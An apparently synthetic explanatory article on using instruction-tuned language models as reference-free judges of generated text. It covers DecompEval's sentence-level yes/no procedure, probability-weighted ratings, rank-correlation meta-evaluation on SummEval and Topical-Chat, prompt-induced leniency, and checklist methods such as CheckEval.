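# Instruction-Tuned Language Models as Reference-Free Judges of Generated Text

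## Scoring generated text without references or training

Natural language generation is the branch of computing in which programs write text for people to read, such as summaries of news articles, replies in a conversation, and translations. For about twenty years, researchers had two main ways to measure the quality of this text. People could rate it, which is slow and expensive, or software could compare it with text that people had written earlier. Since 2023, another method has spread quickly, in which a researcher asks a large language model how good the text is and uses the answer as a score.

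A language model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. A *holistic* judge scores the text directly. Many other judges split a question such as "is this summary coherent?" into narrower *sub-questions*, usually yes/no ones, answer each, and use a rule to turn the answers into one score. The splitting is called *decomposition* and the rule is called *aggregation*. People who build such judges hope for more accurate scores, sub-answers that explain the score, and a judge that still works on new kinds of text. They can test this by comparing the judge's scores with human ones, but the results depend heavily on which humans, texts and statistic they use.

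### What word overlap misses

In their survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) define a *reference* as a text that counts as correct, for instance because a person wrote or checked it. BLEU and ROUGE, the two best-known automatic measures, score a text by the words it shares with a reference. BLEU (2002), which comes from machine translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, and penalises short outputs. ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, puts more weight on the share of the reference that the output recovers. The measures listed in *ROUGE* (2004) count shared n-grams, word sequences and word pairs.

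Lin (2004), who devised ROUGE, gave an example of what n-gram counts miss. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words and one of its three two-word sequences. They therefore get the same score, although the second reverses who was killed. ROUGE-L, a variant that looks for the longest series of words in the same order, distinguishes the two.

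Accounting for word order doesn't solve the larger problem that open-ended text has many good versions. "I'm going hiking" and "Nothing, I'm exhausted" are both fine answers to a question about the weekend, but they share almost no words. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) made this their main argument against overlap measures for dialogue. They also showed that such measures can give nonsense a high score. They joined the ten most common tokens in a dialogue corpus (a full stop, a comma, and words like "the" and "of") into one string and used it as the reply to everything. The string scored 25.6 on F-1, another word-overlap measure, 3.6 points above the dialogue model published with the corpus. Earlier, in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) had found that metrics comparing a reply with a single target reply correlated very weakly with human judgement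 on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical conversations about Ubuntu.

People have to write references, and a task with many good answers needs several per item. The references can also be poor. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked experts to rate the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail, a standard news corpus, alongside machine summaries of the same articles. On a scale of 1 to 5, the references averaged 3.26 for coherence, while summaries that copied the article's first three sentences averaged 4.16. Many of the references were bullet points that someone had run together, and some contained links and teasers for other stories, so similarity to them is a poor measure of a summary's quality.

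### Reference-free, trained and untrained

*Reference-free* scoring evaluates a text without comparing it to one written in advance. The judge may still receive the source document or the conversation so far, and it needs them for some qualities. For example, it can't check whether a summary is accurate without the original article. Each quality being scored, such as coherence or accuracy, is called an *evaluation dimension*, and a text normally gets a separate score on each.

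Without a reference, a metric needs another source for its standard, and training is one option. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines a *trained metric* as one that is fitted to human ratings or taught to tell human-written texts from deliberately bad ones. The bad examples can be easy to make. Ito and colleagues describe metrics whose training data labels a reference "good" and the same reference with words missing "bad". UniEval, from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), is a trained metric that learned from synthetic data of this general kind. An *untrained metric* is not fitted in this way.

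Whether a metric needs a reference is independent of whether it needs training. BLEU needs a reference but no training. USR needs no reference, and its creators, Mehri and Eskenazi, call it unsupervised because the models that score each quality learn from conversations, not from ratings. Ke and colleagues count it as trained because those conversations come from the corpus under evaluation. Their stricter usage is more useful here because a trained metric may do well on the data it learned from and badly elsewhere.

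*Instruction tuning*, the further training of a language model on many tasks described in ordinary language, made it practical to put evaluation questions in plain words to a model that had not been trained as a judge. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets and sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task. They then trained a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on all but one group and tested it on the group left out. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model got worked examples. Training on the same tasks without the instructions led to substantially worse performance on new tasks.

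A judge can do without ratings because a question such as "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?" is one more task described in words, which a model that follows instructions can attempt. How well it does depends partly on its size. In the 2021 experiments, instruction tuning helped the models of 68 and 137 billion parameters and hurt those of 8 billion and below, perhaps because the training tasks used up all the capacity of a small model. That threshold has not held, since DecompEval, an early judge that splits its question sentence by sentence, runs on FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks.

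### SummEval and Topical-Chat

Researchers studying these judges often use two collections of human ratings. One is SummEval, for which Fabbri and colleagues collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from each of 16 systems, 1,600 summaries in total. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary on four dimensions.

The other collection is called Topical-Chat, after a corpus of conversations in which each reply should draw on a supplied fact. Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 conversations from the corpus and gathered six possible next replies for each, for a total of 360. One model generated four of the six under different settings, one was the reply in the original conversation, and a person wrote a new one. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply. Later papers renamed the rating dimensions, and the table uses those names.

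| Dataset | Dimension | What the raters judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence | Whether the sentences build into an organised whole | 1–5 |
| SummEval | Consistency | Whether the article supports every statement | 1–5 |
| SummEval | Fluency | Whether the individual sentences are well formed | 1–5 |
| SummEval | Relevance | Whether the summary keeps the important content and omits the rest | 1–5 |
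| Topical-Chat | Naturalness | Whether a person would naturally say this | 1–3 |
| Topical-Chat | Coherence | Whether the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation | 1–3 |
| Topical-Chat | Engagingness | Whether the reply is interesting or dull | 1–3 |
| Topical-Chat | Groundedness | How well the reply uses the supplied fact | 0–1 |
| Topical-Chat | Understandability | Whether the reply makes sense given what came before | 0–1 |

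In SummEval, "coherence" refers to how well a summary's sentences fit together, while in Topical-Chat it refers to how well a reply fits what other people have said.

Both datasets are also old. The SummEval systems date from 2017 to 2019, and their typical faults, such as a phrase repeated three times or a pronoun with no clear referent, differ from those of current models. Most of those systems still averaged above 4.8 out of 5 on consistency, so a judge's consistency result depends heavily on how it scores a minority of bad summaries.

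### Measuring agreement with human raters

Testing a judge against human ratings is *meta-evaluation*, and the usual statistic is a rank correlation. It measures whether the judge and the humans put the texts in the same order. Suppose three people rate five summaries for coherence and a judge scores the same five between 0 and 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Summary | Human average | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | Difference *d* | *d*² |
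|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.67 | 1 | 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 4.33 | 2 | 0.91 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3.67 | 3 | 0.84 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 3.00 | 4 | 0.62 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 2.00 | 5 | 0.30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With *n* texts and no ties, Spearman's correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here the squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0.

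A Spearman correlation of 0.4 is typical of the better metrics on these datasets. The judge above has this correlation, and it orders seven of the ten pairs among its five texts as the humans do. Kendall's tau, another common rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so here it is also 0.4. On real data, tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation. Metrics with a Spearman correlation of about 0.4 on SummEval have a tau slightly above 0.3, which means that, ignoring ties, they order roughly two-thirds of pairs correctly, compared with half by chance.

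The correlation also doesn't show where the errors fall. The judge in the table fails on only one text, the best one, and gives its highest score to the humans' second choice. A judge that ranked D first and then A, B, C and E would also get exactly 0.4, but using it to pick a winner would select the second-worst summary. The correlation also ignores the sizes of the scores, because it depends only on their order. If every score in the table lay between 0.80 and 0.85 in the same order, ρ would be the same, so a good correlation is no evidence that 0.8 means "good".

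Papers tend to understate how much sample size matters. With 360 replies, a measured correlation of 0.4 could reflect a true value from about 0.3 to about 0.5. That range assumes the replies are independent, but six come from each conversation. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two judges' correlations on Topical-Chat is therefore weak evidence that one judge is better.

The correlation also depends on whether the researcher ranks individual texts or whole systems. For individual summaries, Ke and colleagues report a tau of 0.13 between human ratings of consistency and ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores of each summarisation system before ranking the systems, and got 0.53. Some of the gap may come from their use of eleven references per article, but averaging also cancels a lot of noise. A metric can be decent at choosing between systems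 and nearly useless for a single text. Most results for LLM judges concern single texts, where the old measures are easy to beat. ROUGE-1 has Spearman correlations between 0.12 and 0.33 on the four SummEval dimensions, and BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words, has correlations between 0.18 and 0.32 on the first four dimensions of Topical-Chat.

The highest correlation a judge can reach with human ratings is below 1 in practice, because human raters disagree. On Topical-Chat, two raters' scores correlate at 0.49 on average for naturalness and 0.71 for groundedness. If raters are equally reliable, their errors are independent, and any two of them correlate at *r*, then another rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of *k* others at *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With three raters, this is about 0.60 for naturalness and 0.79 for groundedness. A judge that correlates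 at 0.4 with the average therefore reaches about two-thirds of a fourth human's correlation on naturalness, but only about half on groundedness. Even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.86 on naturalness, because an average of three ratings still contains noise.

SummEval raises the question of which humans a judge should agree with. The experts' first round of ratings produced an agreement coefficient of 0.41 (1 would be full agreement). They then reviewed the cases where they differed most, with each other's scores in view, and the coefficient rose to 0.71, presumably partly because the raters drifted towards one another. The crowd workers reached 0.49 among themselves, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. A judge that reproduced the crowd's average scores perfectly would therefore have a correlation close to zero with the experts' ratings, which Fabbri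 and colleagues chose for testing metrics.

### How common LLM judges have become

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and checked samples by hand. They kept 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of those from before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period, so LLM judges are now more common. Papers with an LLM judge were somewhat more likely than the rest to include human ratings as well, so LLM judges have not clearly replaced human evaluation. Researchers still report BLEU and ROUGE, mostly next to newer measures.

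The use of LLM judges has grown faster than the practice of checking them. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 compared it with human judgement. Yang and colleagues also read 70 papers closely and collected the agreement figures for each dimension. LLM judges did moderately well on overall quality, but for fluency and coherence the median correlation with human raters was about 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between papers.

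## From an evaluation question to a score: the DecompEval procedure

An LLM judge outputs words, so getting a number from it requires a rule. DecompEval, which Ke and colleagues published in July 2023, was the first to state such a rule in full for a judge that splits its question into subquestions. As of late 2026 it is outdated, because its 3-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards and some of the strongest commercial models no longer supply the probabilities its formula needs. The procedure is still worth studying because every step is explicit and later judges mostly keep some steps and replace others.

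### The three steps

Software first splits the evaluated text into sentences. The prompt opens with the instruction "Answer the following yes/no question." The context and the text follow, each with a label ("dialogue history:", "response:"), along with a yes/no question about one dimension. For coherence in dialogue, the question is "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?"

Before putting that question to the model, DecompEval asks a sub-question about each sentence of the reply in turn. Each sub-question is the same question with the sentence's number and text inserted. The whole reply and the conversation stay in the prompt, so the model has the context for each sentence. After each answer, the program appends the sub-question and its answer to the prompt and moves on to the next sentence.

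In symbols, let *s* be the instruction, *c* the context, *x* the text, *q*ₜ the sub-question about sentence *t*, and *a*ₜ the answer to it. The prompt for sentence *t* is

*I*ₜ = (*s*, *c*, *x*, *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ)

and the answer is whichever of two words is likelier to come next:

*a*ₜ = "yes" if P(yes | *I*ₜ) > P(no | *I*ₜ), and "no" otherwise.

Once every sentence has an answer, the program adds the original question to the end of the prompt. This time it keeps the probabilities:

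score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

A text of *n* sentences therefore takes *n* + 1 questions. The model is small enough to answer them quickly. On a single A100 graphics processor, the SummEval run took about 28 minutes and the Topical-Chat run about five.

### A worked example

Suppose someone in a conversation asks "Have you ever been to Norway?" and the reply is "No, but I'd love to see the fjords. My printer is out of ink." We want to evaluate the reply for coherence. All the probabilities below are invented.

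| Step | Question about | Already in the prompt | P(yes) | P(no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentence 1 (fjords) | No answers | 0.71 | 0.12 | "yes" |
| 2 | Sentence 2 (printer) | Answer 1 | 0.22 | 0.51 | "no" |
| 3 | The whole reply | Answers 1 and 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 |

In the last step, "yes" and "no" together have a probability of only 0.60. The other 0.40 belongs to other ways of starting an answer, such as "It" or "The". Dividing by their total of 0.60 makes scores comparable between texts, but it can also hide a low total. Probabilities of 0.042 and 0.018 would also give 0.70, even though the model would be very unlikely to answer with either word. Anyone using the formula should check the total as well as the ratio.

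The prompt for the final question includes the sub-answers only as words, so a "yes" with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one with a probability of 0.99. The model combines the sub-answers itself rather than using a fixed formula, so one "yes" and one "no" could produce a score of 0.70, 0.30 or anything else.

Two examples from Ke and colleagues show how loosely the sub-answers are tied to the score. In the first, a conversation has turned to a crab feast with 100 gallons of soup, and the second of the reply's three sentences asks about a concert. The sub-answers on coherence are yes, no, yes, and the score is 0.855. In the second, a summary of a story about an Iowa chiropractor gets yes, yes, no on relevance, and the score is 0.586. Each text has one "no" out of three. The human ratings, 2.667 on a scale of 1 to 3 and 3.667 on a scale of 1 to 5, become 0.83 and 0.67 when rescaled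 to 0 to 1, so the judge came fairly close in both cases. However, the examples are hand-picked and cover different dimensions. A user can see which sentence got a "no" but not how much that answer lowered the score.

### Where the procedure departs from the pattern

The final question doesn't produce every DecompEval score, and the model's inputs change with the dimension.

| Dataset | Dimension | Input besides the text | Source of the score |
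|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence | Article | Final question |
| SummEval | Consistency | Article | Average over sentences |
| SummEval | Fluency | None | Average over sentences |
| SummEval | Relevance | Reference summary | Final question |
| Topical-Chat | Naturalness | Conversation | Final question |
| Topical-Chat | Coherence | Conversation | Final question |
| Topical-Chat | Engagingness | Conversation and fact | Sum over sentences |
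| Topical-Chat | Groundedness | Fact | Final question |
| Topical-Chat | Understandability | Conversation | Final question |

For consistency and fluency, the program scores each sentence and averages the scores; for engagingness, it adds them. Ke and colleagues took both rules from UniEval, the trained metric they most wanted to compare with, to make the comparison fair. As a result, the best-known version of the procedure doesn't apply to three of the nine dimensions.

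The choice between averaging and adding sentence scores matters a good deal. Suppose a summary has one false sentence that scores 0.05, and its other sentences score 0.95. The average is 0.50 if there are two sentences but 0.77 if there are five, though the error is the same. Adding the scores favors longer texts. A reply of three dull sentences at 0.4 each gets 1.2 for engagingness and beats a single lively sentence at 0.9. People may well find longer replies more engaging, in which case the sum will match their ratings, but so would a score based on length alone.

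DecompEval isn't reference-free when it scores relevance, because the model compares the summary with a reference summary and isn't given the article. The same is true of informativeness, which Ke and colleagues use for texts generated from structured data. Relying on references is a weakness because many of those in CNN/DailyMail are poor. It would be easy to replace the reference with the article in a model that accepts long inputs, but DecompEval's input limit was 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is too short for some news stories.

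The exact wording of the questions seems to matter less. Ke and colleagues tried seven versions of each Topical-Chat question, varying the auxiliary verbs, synonyms or word order, and the correlations with human ratings stayed fairly stable.

### Likelihoods and ratings

Several other methods for scoring text with a language model appeared in the same few months of 2023. Ke and colleagues describe their work as the first to use instruction-tuned models for evaluation without further training, but GPTScore had already done this in February, with FLAN-T5 among its models. DecompEval added the step of splitting the evaluation question into subquestions.

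Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, put no evaluation question to the model. Their prompt asks the model to write the kind of text under evaluation. For the fluency of a summary, it begins "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". The program then takes the existing summary and computes how probable it is as a continuation:

GPTScore = Σ *w*ₜ log P(*h*ₜ | *h*₁ … *h*ₜ₋₁, prompt)

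Here *h*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the summary and *w*ₜ is its weight, which Fu and colleagues set equal for all tokens. If a summary had three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, its average log-probability would be (−0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92) / 3 = −1.07. Less probable tokens would lower this average.

This method works even if the model can't answer questions. Fu and colleagues ran it on 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-2, which has no instruction tuning. But the method scores text by its probability, which is different from its quality. A correct summary will lose points for containing an unusual surname, and a bland one will gain points for being bland. In most of the settings Fu and colleagues tried, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback, did worse than the earlier text-davinci-001. They left the reason open.

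Asking for a rating is more direct. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (March 2023) contains an early prompt of this sort, which asks the model to score a text on one dimension from 0 to 100 and describes what 0 and 100 mean. A variant uses one to five stars. The program only has to read the number from the model's answer.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, refines the rating by having the model write its own list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article and identifying its main points. The model writes the steps from a description of the task and a definition of the dimension, and they then become part of the prompt for every text. The method does not use decomposition, because the model never answers the steps one by one. Somebody should also read the steps before use, because one of those in the paper's overview figure sets a scale of 1 to 10 but gives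 5 as the highest score.

Liu and colleagues noticed two faults in the ratings that came back. The models nearly always wrote whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, and one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated. The result was a large number of ties. Their remedy was to weight each possible rating *s*ᵢ by its probability:

score = Σ *s*ᵢ P(*s*ᵢ)

Suppose one summary has probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the ratings 2, 3 and 4, while another has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 3 for both, but the probability-weighted scores are 3.2 and 2.8. DecompEval's formula also computes a weighted score, with "yes" worth 1 and "no" worth 0. For its sub-answers, however, DecompEval keeps only the more likely word instead of weighting by probability as G-Eval does.

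On SummEval, the weighting raised G-Eval's average Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. Kendall's tau with GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attributed to ties having inflated the unweighted version's result.

Two years later, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) provided stronger evidence in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested four models on two collections in which people had marked the better of two responses, and compared the weighted average with the single most likely judgement. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of this advantage came from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B rated responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, its most likely rating was the same for both responses in 35% of the pairs on one collection. In those pairs, the average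 picked the better response 69% of the time.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses the weighted rating, with GPT-4o as the judge and a scale of 0 to 100. For example, a 60% probability of "30" and a 40% probability of "40" give a score of 34. A scale this long only works if the model's vocabulary contains each number as a single token. A model that writes "30" as "3" and then "0" needs a shorter scale or a more complicated calculation.

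### Judges that reason first

Wang and colleagues found that having a judge write an explanation before giving a rating often made the scores worse. When they used the weighted average to rate responses, leaving out the explanation gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B rating single responses, accuracy on one collection rose from 72.7% with an explanation to 79.3% without; for GPT-4o, it rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

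They argue that a model that has written an argument for a 6 will then write "6" with near certainty. The probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty, so averaging them adds little. The measured spread of the ratings fits this account, and for GPT-4o it was less than half as wide after an explanation. The finding has limits. When the smaller models chose directly between two responses, they usually needed the explanation, and without it one of them fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. The explanations were also brief, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are trained extensively to reason before they answer, and the benefit of that reasoning may outweigh the loss of useful probabilities, particularly for dimensions that require reasoning to judge, such as factual consistency.

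Users of the strongest commercial models often can't get token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop any request for them unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude through code written for OpenAI's models, lists the request for probabilities as "Ignored".

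Turning reasoning off hasn't always been enough either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user could get the probability of the chosen word from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but got a server error when asking for two or more candidates, and the yes/no formula needs two. A later post reports success with GPT-5.4 but failure with its smaller version, so the errors may have been temporary.

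| Method | What it needs from the model | Use when probabilities are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text (GPTScore) | The probability of every token in a text the user supplies | Impossible |
| Yes/no ratio (DecompEval) | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" | Only by repeated sampling |
| Weighted rating (G-Eval) | The probability of each rating | Only by repeated sampling |
| Written rating | A number in the answer | Works as before |

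GPTScore requires the most access of the four methods. It needs the model's probabilities for a text that the model didn't write, so an interface that gives probabilities only for the model's own output isn't enough. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines have all the probabilities and can use any of the four methods.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Liu and colleagues had to do this in 2023 because GPT-4 didn't output token probabilities at the time. They drew 20 ratings per text at temperature 1, where the model picks each word in proportion to its probability. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) reports the same method, although its judge compares each response with a reference. Developers can no longer set the temperature for OpenAI's reasoning models, so they can't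 control how much the samples vary.

Twenty samples are also too few to rank similar texts reliably. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 for one text and 0.8 for another, the counts will tie or come out in the wrong order nearly 30% of the time. And if all 20 answers usually agree, most texts will score exactly 0 or 1, so many will tie. DecompEval's sub-answers don't have this problem because the method uses them only as words, not as probabilities. A judge that computes its score directly from the sub-answers, without a final question, can run on any model.

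### When the judge leans towards "yes"

All the yes/no methods assume that the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" reflect the text, but they may also reflect the prompt or a general tendency of the model to agree. DecompEval's score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)), where *L* = ln(P(yes) / P(no)) is the log-odds. Suppose something unrelated to the text adds 1 to *L* on every question. In the Norway example, the final log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.85, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.86. The log-odds for the sentence about the printer rise from −0.84 to 0.16, so its answer changes from "no" to "yes", which could raise the final score further.

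If the shift is the same for every text and no sub-answers flip, the order of the final scores doesn't change, and neither does their rank correlation with human ratings. A judge can therefore do well in a meta-evaluation while answering "yes" to far too many sub-questions. A shift that varies from text to text is worse because it also changes the order.

One known source of such shifts is the worked examples in many prompts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (November 2026) on a judge that checks answers to questions about videos. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, sees only text. It compares a generated answer with the correct one and accepts it if "Yes" is more likely than "No", the same rule that DecompEval uses for sub-answers. The researchers kept the generated answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Two people labelled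 200 answers from each of two datasets without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements.

| Worked examples (yes : no) | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 : 2 (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples weighted towards "yes" raised acceptance to 20 to 30 percentage points above the human level, but examples weighted just as heavily towards "no" didn't lower it. With the yes-weighted set, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 7, compared with 33 and 30 for the no-weighted set.

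Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "yes" examples strengthen that lean while "no" examples must first overcome it. They didn't record the underlying probabilities, and their results only weakly support this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three cases out of four.

The jump is too large to dismiss easily, but it comes from a single set of four examples, which the researchers used on both datasets. That set also had a different mix of question types from the others. In a second test with one example per prompt, acceptance was higher on average with "yes" examples than with "no" examples, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA, but one of the two "yes" examples gave slightly lower acceptance on NExT-QA than one of the two "no" examples. It's fairly safe to conclude that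 worked examples can make a judge much too lenient. The claim that they can't make it too strict is based on one small judge and one set of examples, with an imbalance no greater than three to one.

DecompEval has no worked examples of this kind, but it builds up something similar as it answers. By the time it reaches the sixth sentence of a good summary, the prompt contains five questions in the same format, each followed by "yes". Ke and colleagues expected these earlier answers to help as examples for the later ones. If they work like the examples in the video study, they will also make another "yes" more likely, and a bad sentence near the end of a mostly good text will be easier to miss than the same sentence at the start. The size of the shift would then depend on the text's length and the order of its sentences, so it could change rankings. The video study doesn't test this, but a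 simple test would be to move the bad sentence and see whether its answer changes.

Asking each sub-question in a fresh prompt would remove the build-up, but would also lose whatever the earlier answers contribute. For ordinary worked examples, Ahmad and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of "yes" and "no", averaging results over at least four sets of examples, and comparing them with a prompt that has none. They also suggest calibration, in which the user estimates how far the prompt alone favours "yes", for instance by running it with an empty text, and subtracts that amount from the log-odds. They expect this to work but haven't tried it. Balancing the examples corrects the acceptance rate but little else. Across the whole experiment, the judge's agreement with the human labels stayed between 0.17 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the two people agreed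 with each other at about 0.69.

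## Where the sub-questions come from

DecompEval's sub-questions take no effort to write because each one repeats the original question for a single sentence. Most later judges use new questions, which a person or a model has to write.

### Dividing the text, the dimension or the instruction

Suppose that, according to a news article, the Harbour Bridge will close for repairs from 3 March to 30 June, buses will use the tunnel instead, the work will cost £4 million, and the bridge opened in 1931. A user asks a model to summarise the article for commuters in at most two sentences and to include the date the bridge reopens. The model writes: "The Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1931, will close for repairs on 3 March. The work will cost £4 million."

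We want to score this summary for relevance. The sub-questions depend on what we divide.

| Division | Sub-questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text, by sentence | Is the first sentence important? Is the second? | Yes, no |
| Text, by claim | Is it important that the bridge opened in 1931? That it closes on 3 March? That the closure is for repairs? That the work costs £4 million? | No, yes, yes, no |
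| Dimension | Does the summary cover the critical points? Does it leave out minor details? | No, no |
| Instruction | Does the summary include the reopening date? Does it include what commuters need to know? Does it have at most two sentences? | No, no, yes |

Splitting by claim separates the useful closing date from the useless opening year, which share a sentence. But neither way of splitting the text can reveal an omission. The summary has no claim about the reopening date, so there is no question about it. Dividing the dimension can catch the omission, although the judge must identify the critical points. Dividing the instruction produces a question about the missing date. It also produces one about length, which is unrelated to relevance, so this division suits a single overall score better than a separate score for each dimension.

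Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found the omission problem when judges compared answers with a reference. On two of the three datasets, the correct label depended on whether the answer was complete, and splitting the answer into claims was less accurate than a holistic prompt for every judge. On one of these two, splitting the reference instead and checking whether the answer covered each piece was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, where the danger is a false claim, splitting the answer worked about as well as the holistic prompt or better. A reference-free judge could split the source article instead of a reference and check coverage in the same way.

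### Who writes the questions

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, present a software library that reimplements published checklist methods, and sort them into five types.

| Type | Starting material | Checklist applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task, sometimes with a reference answer | One item |
| Contrastive | Better and worse responses to the task | One item |
| Deductive | Dimensions that experts have defined | Whole dataset |
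| Inductive | Feedback, reviews or other observations | Whole dataset |
| Interactive | Remarks from people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate | Whole dataset |

An "item" here is one input, such as one article to summarise. All summaries of that article can share its checklist, so a per-item checklist is good for picking the best one. Comparing summaries of different articles is harder, because four out of five means less on an easy checklist than on a demanding one. A checklist for the whole dataset avoids this problem, and it's short enough for someone to read every question before use. However, its questions have to be general, so they can be about "critical points" but not about the date a bridge reopens.

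TICK (2024) is the standard example of the direct type. A model reads the user's instruction and writes yes/no questions about it, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Zhou and Tan tested their version on 100 pairs from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is labelled as better. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and GPT-5 answered them. The better response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and tied in 15. Ties are hard to avoid when a checklist has only a few questions, because few scores are possible.

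Such a request can be simple. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), which uses checklists to train models, asks for an exhaustive list of questions whose answers are all "yes" if and only if the response is completely correct. The prompt excludes anything that would merely improve a response and requires the most important questions to come first. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote five to eight questions per instruction.

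Contrastive methods show the model some responses before it writes the questions. *RubricCraft* (2026) uses an invented example to explain why this might help. A user wants a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. Someone who hasn't seen any responses might write three criteria: the column exists, the totals are correct, and no other sheet is modified. But one attempt pastes in the totals as fixed numbers instead of formulas, and another restyles a header on a different sheet. The criteria don't settle whether the first attempt should pass or whether the second counts as a modification, and these gaps are easy to miss without seeing the attempts.

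There is little evidence so far that contrast helps. In Zhou and Tan's test, a contrastive method had 70 wins, 16 losses and 14 ties, slightly worse than TICK. They also tried every type except the interactive one on authors' replies to 100 peer reviews. The scores' correlations with the reviewers' ratings ranged from 0.19 to 0.27, too narrow a range to rank the methods on 100 texts.

### CheckEval

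Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, developed the best-known deductive method and published the final version at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. (Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024), in *Check-Eval*, describe a different method with almost the same name.)

People first divide each dimension into sub-dimensions. For fluency in SummEval, these are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues tried leaving this step to a model, but its sub-dimensions often departed from the dataset's definitions, for instance by mixing up coherence and fluency. People also write one or more *seed questions* for each sub-dimension, phrased so that "yes" always indicates better text.

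GPT-4o then expands the seeds in two ways. *Diversification* adds questions from other angles, and *elaboration* adds narrower ones. For example, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" leads to a question about the spelling of proper nouns. Finally, GPT-4o removes questions that don't fit the dimension, that repeat others, or for which "yes" doesn't indicate better text.

| SummEval questions | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
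|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Added by diversification | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Added by elaboration | 13 | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| Removed by the filter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Final checklist | 23 | 29 | 35 | 26 |

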